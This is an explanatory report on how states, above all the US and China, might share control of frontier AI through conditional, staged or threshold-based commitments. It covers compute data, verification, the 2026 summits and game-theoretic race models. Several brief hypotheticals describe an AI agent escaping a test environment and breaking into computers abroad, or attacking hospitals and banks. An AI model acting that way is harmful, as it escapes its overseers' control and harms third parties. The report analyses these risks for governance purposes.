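# Conditional and staged commitments by states to share control of advanced AI

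## What would it mean for states to share control of AI, and to promise it conditionally?

States share control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when two or more of them give a common body some say over how companies and governments build and run it. The body's powers can range from a right to hear about accidents to outright ownership of the machines. A government that gives up such powers while its rivals keep theirs may fall behind them. Proposals for sharing control therefore tend to make each state's commitment conditional on the others doing the same. They often also set a timetable, so that each state gives up a little control, watches what the others do, and then gives up a little more.

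### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company trains such a system by running an enormous number of calculations over an enormous amount of data for weeks or months. It then needs more machinery to run the system for customers. The specialised chips that do this work, and the data centres that house them, are called compute. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, a leading chip cost $34,000 in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them.

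American and Chinese projects account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, as the writer Poleg shows in a chart of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. The report also says that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much smaller share of computing power because many of its chips are weaker models.

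Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by then, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat their figures for China as lower bounds, because outsiders can see so little of the compute there. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports very different figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which put 39% of global "intelligent computing capacity" in China and 31% in the United States. The two sets of figures probably count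 different machines. The customs-based estimate is the better guide to frontier AI, but a Chinese negotiator could cite the Academy's figures instead.

Compute is the part of AI that a shared body could most easily count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data, algorithms and skilled people. Datasets and algorithms are easily copied and can be used in two places at once, whereas a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Talent is hard to measure. Large data centres are big and use a lot of power, and their chips have known specifications and come from very few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps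 in making AI chips have between one and three.

Counting chips can't fully establish how capable or dangerous an AI system is. Better algorithms let the same chips produce a stronger system each year, and some small specialised models may be dangerous without much compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are also much harder to count from a distance than for an inspector to count on site. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

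### A ladder of shared control

The weakest form of sharing is to notify other states of incidents. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escapes a company's test environment and breaks into computers abroad. The company's government would contact the others through an agreed channel and explain what had happened. Diplomats call this kind of voluntary step a confidence-building measure, meaning one that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what a state may do. The state suffers some embarrassment and gives up the chance to keep the incident secret.

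At the next level of sharing, states report large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required American developers to report any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Under a shared version, each government would pass such reports to a common office. It would lose the element of surprise, since rivals would learn that a large system was coming, and roughly how large, perhaps months before its release. How much a government revealed would depend on the reporting threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by Belfield's figure, which exceeds even the highest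 of these thresholds.

A report may be false, so the next step is to admit inspectors for verification, which means checking, by means each side accepts, that the others have done what they promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might check a data centre. They would match each chip's unique identifier against the declared list, then compare the site's expected and actual electricity use. At roughly 1,000 watts a chip, 100,000 declared chips should use about 100 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, and a meter reading far above the expected total would call for an explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds searches for undeclared sites and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

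A state that lets inspectors count its chips loses privacy on its own soil. The inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets, and an honest count may itself be embarrassing. China's count could reveal which chips got past American export controls.

Up to this point the shared body has only oversight, meaning it can receive reports, inspect and publish findings, while states keep the decisions. It can announce that a government has hidden a cluster of chips, but it cannot have the cluster switched off. Executive control begins when the body itself can decide, whether by licensing or forbidding AI projects or by owning or operating them. The body has executive control if a member state's training run stops when the body objects to it, and only oversight if the run goes ahead and the state just faces criticism.

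A joint licence is the least demanding way for states to share control of AI. Sastry and colleagues list "multiparty control" of risky training runs, in which several parties must consent before a run can start, among the uses of compute. Belfield discusses a domestic version, in which a regulator approves frontier training runs in advance, much as regulators already do for rocket launches and some hazardous biological experiments. A state that moved this approval to a shared body would give up its final say. If decisions had to be unanimous, any rival on the board could block its companies' most valuable project, and under majority voting the state could be outvoted even if it had allies.

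At the highest level of shared control, states own and operate AI infrastructure together. Tolga Bilge's proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would restrict models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to a single Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Training GPT-4 took about two hundred times that amount, so the laboratory would have a monopoly on the kind of system the public has used since 2023. Member states would give up their independent frontier AI industries, which they could otherwise fall back on if the scheme collapsed.

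States that jointly owned a data centre would also have to trust its host, since the data centre has to be on some state's territory. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever physically holds a chip can shut others out by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. A host that seized the data centre might have a short breakout time, which is the time a state would need after breaking an agreement to gain an advantage others could not undo.

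In practice, oversight and executive control can be hard to tell apart. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty's own body assesses whether it can still be sure that chips are not doing forbidden work. If it cannot, their owners must power them off. The assessment resembles an inspector's finding, but it has the force of an order, so it belongs with executive control. Belfield's plan for a chip treaty is harder to classify. States would keep making their own decisions, but a state without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. For a country that makes none of its own, this condition may have much the same effect as a licence.

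The ladder also depends on a government controlling what it offers to share. Most of the compute belongs to private companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. If the United States promised to admit inspectors, they would therefore have to enter one company's premises to examine another's work, and the government would need the legal power to compel both companies to cooperate. Belfield starts with domestic regulation and builds the international bodies on it, which seems the right order.

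### Ways of making the promise conditional

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds a state only once named others, or enough others, are bound too. It can take at least five forms.

- A unilateral offer is a public statement by one government: "we will if you will". Nobody else has to sign anything, and the government that made the offer usually judges for itself whether the others have met its terms.
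- A treaty with a participation threshold binds nobody until a set number or weight of states has joined. A state can therefore ratify early without any duty to act alone.
- With matching contributions, each state ties the size of what it gives to what the others give. It might put one chip into a joint data centre for every chip from the rest, up to a ceiling.
- A staged treaty arranges a staged transfer, which means handing over powers in a fixed order of steps, each released when the one before it is complete. Members might report their training runs first, and open their data centres only after every member's reports were in.
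- A promise with snapback contains a clause that restores the earlier position automatically if a party breaks its promise. If inspectors found a secret cluster in one country, the others would at once be free to resume the training they had given up.

Negotiators can combine these, and the details determine which states can block a treaty. For example, a treaty on inspections might bind nobody until states with 95% of the world's AI compute have joined. By Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, everyone except China adds up to about 90%, so China could block the treaty by staying out, as could the United States. At a threshold of 85%, only the United States could block it. If the drafters measured compute by ownership instead, China's share would be just over 5%, barely enough to block the treaty at the 95% threshold. If they simply required forty ratifications, the treaty could take effect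 without either country, but it would then govern very little frontier AI. A state with a blocking share can delay joining to win concessions, because the others need its membership.

One weakness of snapback is that a rival still knows what its inspectors saw, even after a state regains the right to train whatever it likes.

The promise "we will if you will" also leaves the timing open. It may mean "after you", so that one state opens its data centres only once it has seen the other do so. One state then has to go first, and it is exposed until the other follows. If both governments mean "after you", neither will act, even if both are sincere. The promise may instead mean "at the same time as you", so that both states' duties begin on the same day, as they do when a treaty enters into force, and neither has to go first.

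Even when states begin their duties at the same time, one may finish before the other. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. If equal-sized teams of inspectors started work in the United States and China on the same day, they would very likely finish in one country long before the other, leaving the fully inspected country to wait.

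Whether states could share control of AI through conditional and staged commitments depends on three questions. Do states hold back because others have not committed, or would they refuse anyway? If they are waiting for each other, can these commitments get them to act? And what happened when governments tried to share control of armies and earlier technologies, such as atomic energy, civil aviation and satellites?

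## What have governments agreed so far, and has any offered to share control if others do?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military action. None of these commitments goes beyond the lowest rung of the ladder of shared control. In the statements and remarks that news outlets reported from their September and November meetings, neither president offered to give a shared body power over frontier AI if the other did the same, and President Trump came close to ruling it out. The member states of the European Union have gone much further among themselves, but they hold little of the world's compute.

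### The September dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, as reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the governments announced new channels for consultation. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, specialists were unsure how much these channels would achieve.

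The United States and China reached a firmer agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items, so both governments have publicly confirmed the core of the agreement.

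The US and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. The difference is mostly harmless, but anyone drafting a treaty would have to settle it, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A ban on superintelligence in Trump's sense would cover all of today's AI products, which the researchers' definition excludes.

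The accounts also differ slightly on what the dialogue is for. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The American text describes the dialogue as an exchange of views. Jointly preventing misuse would require the two governments to act, but Wang did not say how.

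The dialogue falls below the ladder because talks of this kind give nobody any power. The channel comes nearer to the lowest level, at which states notify each other of incidents, but having a channel doesn't oblige a government to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers would count, or only one that brought down a power grid, and whether a government would still have to call if a company contained the accident within an hour. Until the two sides settle such questions, each can decide case by case whether to report, and each will be most tempted to keep quiet when the incident is embarrassing.

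Even a vague channel could help a lot in a crisis. If AI agents running on servers in one country started attacking banks in the other, the victim's government couldn't easily tell an accident from a crime or an act of war, and it might have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. A prompt explanation from the other government could prevent a mistake, if officials believed it. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

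A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

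Confidence-building measures like these are easy to agree on because going first carries little risk for either side. A government that sets up and staffs a line doesn't slow its own AI projects or give its rival anything to exploit. The September agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether either government would take a step that its rival could exploit.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is useful and would reveal little, because each government would learn how the other looks for, say, a model's ability to help build a weapon,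 without learning what any particular model can do. If they also exchanged the results, they would be close to the second level of the ladder, where states report their large training runs.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue that month. The Korea Times had interpreted "by November" as a reference to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so it may have been the November round.

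The Chinese side published an account the same day. The two governments would draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

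Trump went further when he was back in Washington. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observes that this was a change, since he had insisted until then that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. But nobody has announced what the guardrails are, when the two governments will negotiate them or how they would apply. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump described them to Fox News as "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A guardrail could be anything from a common list of safety tests to a joint licence, though the word "moderate" suggests something nearer the list of tests.

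Bessent announced the other result in a television interview the same day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to the American broadcaster VOA, the promise appears in no written statement from the talks, so for now it rests on one official's account of a private conversation. President Biden and Xi reached a similar but much narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

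It is also a promise about how each country will run its own forces and involves no shared body, so it does not belong on the ladder. Each government would judge for itself which actions are "major" and how much a human has to do. On a loose reading, an officer spending five seconds approving a machine's list of targets would count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

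The Chinese and US militaries both want more automation. Liao says that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The promise that Bessent described is loose enough to permit both policies.

### Tighter chip controls and the American lead

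Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, the rules on which chips companies may supply to other countries. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Renting had given Chinese companies a way to use chips they could not buy. The most advanced chip they can still buy, under licence, is Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply.

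The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump told reporters that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, although he conceded that China would then make its own.

In principle, the United States could trade access to its chips. Belfield's proposed chip treaty, for example, would give states access to advanced chips once they regulate AI properly. Washington could offer China better chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, and withdraw the offer if the inspectors were turned away. Neither Trump nor Bessent has made such a link in their reported remarks. For now the controls serve to keep China behind. They may also make a later bargain harder, because compute gets harder to count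 as China builds its own chip industry. A shared data centre on neutral ground would face another difficulty because Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

The American argument for refusing to share is that the country is ahead and should stay there. After the September summit, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in an interview in November. He argued that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. He treated the military understanding as unrelated to competition. Frudd's article gives no evidence for his sweeping claim about the attacks.

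A conditional commitment helps a government that would share control if it could be sure that others would too. Trump's objection was that the leader loses by sharing, and that would remain true even if China kept every promise. Taken at his word, he would reject even a treaty with a perfect participation threshold. His administration's view of international bodies has also been consistent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump rejected global regulation again in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

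There are reasons not to take Trump entirely at his word. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, but two months later he was promising joint guardrails. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home from a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His position may depend more on events than on principle. He may also mean only that he opposes a global regulator, while still wanting a deal between two countries. Such a deal could include inspections, but he would have to set aside his view that the leader shouldn't open up.

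### China's position

Chinese officials speak much more warmly about shared rules. At the Geneva talks in 2024, they said they wanted a global framework with broad consensus and the United Nations as the main channel. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology. Those are the aims of a forum, and a body that could inspect data centres or license training runs would need quite different powers.

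China's preference for the UN makes sense because it has so little compute. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so the United States has no more votes there than a country with no AI compute, even though it has most of the world's supply. China would also have less to lose from limits on frontier AI, since a cap on the size of training runs would stop the leader first and give everyone else time to catch up. Trump made a similar argument in September, saying that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

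China may still be sincere. Its leaders may both fear losing control of AI and want to catch up, and the same policy would serve both purposes. But Xi's public statements don't reveal which powers he would give up. He told Trump in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint. A government could say this in support of a hotline or a jointly owned laboratory. A testable offer would be much more specific, such as admitting foreign inspectors to China's largest data centres on the day the United States admitted them to its own.

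### The United Nations, Europe and other states

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution limits both to non-military uses of AI. Neither body can demand a report from a government or send inspectors into a data centre, so neither has even oversight as defined here. The panel could still help later negotiations if it persuaded rival governments to agree on what the dangers are.

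The EU is the main exception to the general pattern. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models on behalf of all 27 member states. It can demand documents, test a model, fine its developer and, in serious cases, have the model taken off the European market. This gives a shared body executive control over sales in Europe. An EU regulation binds all member states from the same date, so none had to wait for the others.

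The EU example is a limited model for the United States and China. EU members already had a common court, a common market and decades of experience making law together, and none of them was giving up a lead in frontier AI. The Commission can keep an American model off the EU market, but it can't stop a company from training one in the United States.

Other governments have mostly cooperated on testing. In November 2023 the United Kingdom brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park, where they signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain also founded a government institute to test advanced models. A year later it joined Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and several others in a network of such institutes, whose members compare methods and run joint exercises. China was not a founding member, and Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would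 begin to make up for its absence. None of these arrangements commits a member to hand over further powers once the United States and China do.

### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for stronger action comes from the industry. Two of the leading AI companies had warned before the September summit that the technology could threaten humanity, and Trump asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that doubted people could keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are and urged researchers to leave what he called the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports.

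None of this commits a state to anything. Companies can slow their own work, but they can't admit foreign inspectors to a rival's data centre or sign a treaty with China. Ansari's post, as VOA quotes it, also sets no conditions on what China does. An American pause on those terms would be unilateral, and critics would object that China might carry on. Such calls matter here mainly because they could make it harder for a president to refuse a deal.

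### Do the agreements lead anywhere?

Hopeful analysts put most weight on the mechanisms for continuing talks. The September summit produced no breakthrough, but some analysts cited by CBS News thought it important because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the May summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, sees an advantage in starting with easy subjects such as farm trade, because early results can build trust, and he counts AI and chips among the contentious ones (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

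The trade talks offer a modest test of Chen's idea. The two governments agreed in September to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, a matching contribution. They chose goods of little strategic value, such as farm products and holiday decorations. Their joint Board of Trade first met on 13 November, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no starting date for the tariff cuts. If the two governments are this slow to cut tariffs on such goods, they are unlikely to move quickly on data centres.

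Sceptics think the relationship can support little more cooperation than it does now. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and warned against "excessive illusions". The friendliness also depends a good deal on the two leaders. The Straits Times reports that Trump assured Xi that the two countries would get along while both men were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. China would have to consider whether an American promise made now would still hold after the people who made it leave office.

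The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Since 2024 the two governments have added an incident channel and, according to Bessent, a wider promise about military decisions. But neither has publicly accepted any limit on its frontier AI projects, and the competition over chips has intensified. Still, the channel is only a few months old, and two governments that had never discussed accidents would struggle to negotiate inspections. A written list of incidents that each side must report would be a real improvement, and neither would lose its place in the AI race by agreeing to one.

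Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the wider agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any text on guardrails agreed there will therefore probably be a bargain between the two countries, with little input from the rest of the G20.

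## Why would each state wait for the others to move first?

Whether a sincere government waits for the others depends largely on how badly it would fare if it shared control of frontier AI alone, and on how likely it thinks they are to follow. An invented example with two states can show how confident a government would have to be that the other will follow before it would move first.

### The two-thirds threshold

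Each state must choose whether to share control or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are scores for how good each outcome is for that state. The other state faces the same table.

| | The other state shares | The other state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This state shares | 4 | 0 |
| This state holds back | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both share. But a state that shares alone gets nothing, perhaps because its rival learns its secrets and then overtakes it. Let p be the chance that the other state shares. Sharing is then worth 4p on average, and holding back is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). So sharing pays only if

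4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will hold back, even though it would much rather that both shared. If its rival has the same doubts, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

Now suppose the payoff for holding back alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the state that keeps its AI projects to itself would come to dominate the other. Holding back is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Even a state that was certain its rival would share would hold back, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The rival reasons the same way, so both hold back and get 2 again.

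Game theorists call the first version an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. The second is the prisoner's dilemma. For a treaty in an assurance game, good evidence that the other side will share is enough. That evidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever holds back.

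### Which game are the states in?

People who disagree about AI treaties often disagree about which of these games the United States and China are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes this passage and takes the opposite view. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the pessimistic view as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and the intensity of the rivalry. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so every country does less safety work than they would all choose together.

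In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is usually seen as a reason to race. They argue that such a powerful technology would also make racing extremely dangerous, because a race could start a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the AI. If so, states that care most about survival would prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, which is roughly an assurance game.

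*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines both games in a single model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one that skimps on precautions. Whoever gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If one or both accelerate, both lose c because of the extra danger.

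A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c from the shared danger. Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B), and caution against an accelerating rival cuts a country's chance of being first from 50% to 30% (x). The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the loss from the shared danger is less than 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more, they are in an assurance game. Nobody can measure any of these quantities, so two sensible governments could look at the same AI systems and disagree about which game they are in.

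This model may make caution look worse than it is, because it assumes that one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm to everyone. Under that assumption, a country whose rival has already accelerated gains no safety by being careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, and it seems likely that they are.

Which game the states are in may also depend on what they propose to share. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, also called assurance games. By that reasoning, the United States and China could be in an assurance game over test methods and a prisoner's dilemma over a joint laboratory.

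### Why a stronger state's promise is hard to believe

Even two states that both want to share control need a reason to trust each other's promises. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compared states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Both would accept a deal to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff to enforce it, neither can convince the other that he will keep it. This is the commitment problem, and it arises even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

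People who cheat each other once can often learn to cooperate if they expect to meet again. That doesn't help the gunslingers, because a dead man can't retaliate. Fearon finds that a peace between states can hold without an outside enforcer only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks and a 40% chance if the other side does, an advantage of 30 points. If war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 points, the combined cost is only 20, so no deal is safe. Fearon doubts that many wars have started for this reason alone. Even in July 1914, he says, leaders did not think that one side was bound to attack whatever settlement they reached.

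*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects to be much stronger in a few years can promise not to use its strength, but by then nobody will be able to hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. A deal can itself cause such a shift, because a concession can strengthen an adversary, which can then demand more.

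Both problems could affect a bargain over AI. The leader in AI might promise in 2027 that it will give a shared body the power to license its training runs in 2029. If its AI projects go well, it may be so far ahead by 2029 that the others can do little if it breaks its promise. A follower would therefore be unwise to give up much in 2027 in return for that promise.

The leader also has reason to doubt the follower's promises. The follower might agree to a cap on training runs, then start to fear that the cap will make the leader's advantage permanent. If it thinks it will soon be too late to catch up, it has a strong reason to cheat early, and the leader knows this. The leader could try to reassure the follower by supplying better chips, but that would make the follower stronger, as in Powell's second case. Trump's remark that a leader doesn't "open it up" bluntly expresses the same worry.

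How serious this problem is depends on whether falling behind in AI would be fatal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post that applies Fearon's theory, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to superintelligence. Fearon himself is less worried. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, with no way to rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Nuclear weapons make even North Korea, with its tiny economy, very hard to invade.

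If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that shares control too early could still survive, retaliate and bargain again, so its position is better than the gunslinger's. He allows that AI could help a state seize less important territory or temporarily cripple an opponent's military communications. Even if he is right, leaders may act on their fears. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI.

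### Waiting for the other country's legislature

The discussion so far has treated each state as a single decision-maker. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with foreigners and with the people at home whose consent it needs. A deal has to be acceptable to both, so a president who signs a treaty sincerely may still be unable to carry it out.

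American treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 out of 100 can block one. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the Senate voted it down three years later. Any government that had changed its policy because he signed would have moved too soon.

In the payoff example, suppose Beijing is 80% sure that the president means to share control. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so Beijing would share if the president could commit the United States alone. But suppose Beijing also thinks that a sincere president would have only a 70% chance of getting the treaty through the Senate. It then puts the chance that the United States will share at 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which is below the threshold, so it waits for ratification.

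A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can then cancel it more easily. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump pulled out in 2018. China's legislature is much less likely to defy its leaders, so American doubts about China centre more on secret cheating, which a ratification vote would not settle. Negotiators can also use domestic opposition as an excuse. An American delegation can say that the Senate would never accept foreign inspectors, and the Chinese side can't easily tell whether this is true.

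In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out that a ruling party that wants to stay in power may choose short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. They list these electoral "nested games" among the things their model leaves out. A promise to transfer powers over ten years would have to survive two or three American presidential elections.

### What models of AI races add

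Formal models make it easier to see which assumptions lead to a race, though they can't predict what states will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which runs from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

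Suppose that teams' skills can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both are fully careful and the chance is zero. These percentages come from an artificial scoring system and aren't forecasts, but the direction is plausible: hostility makes teams less careful, and in this case so do extra competitors.

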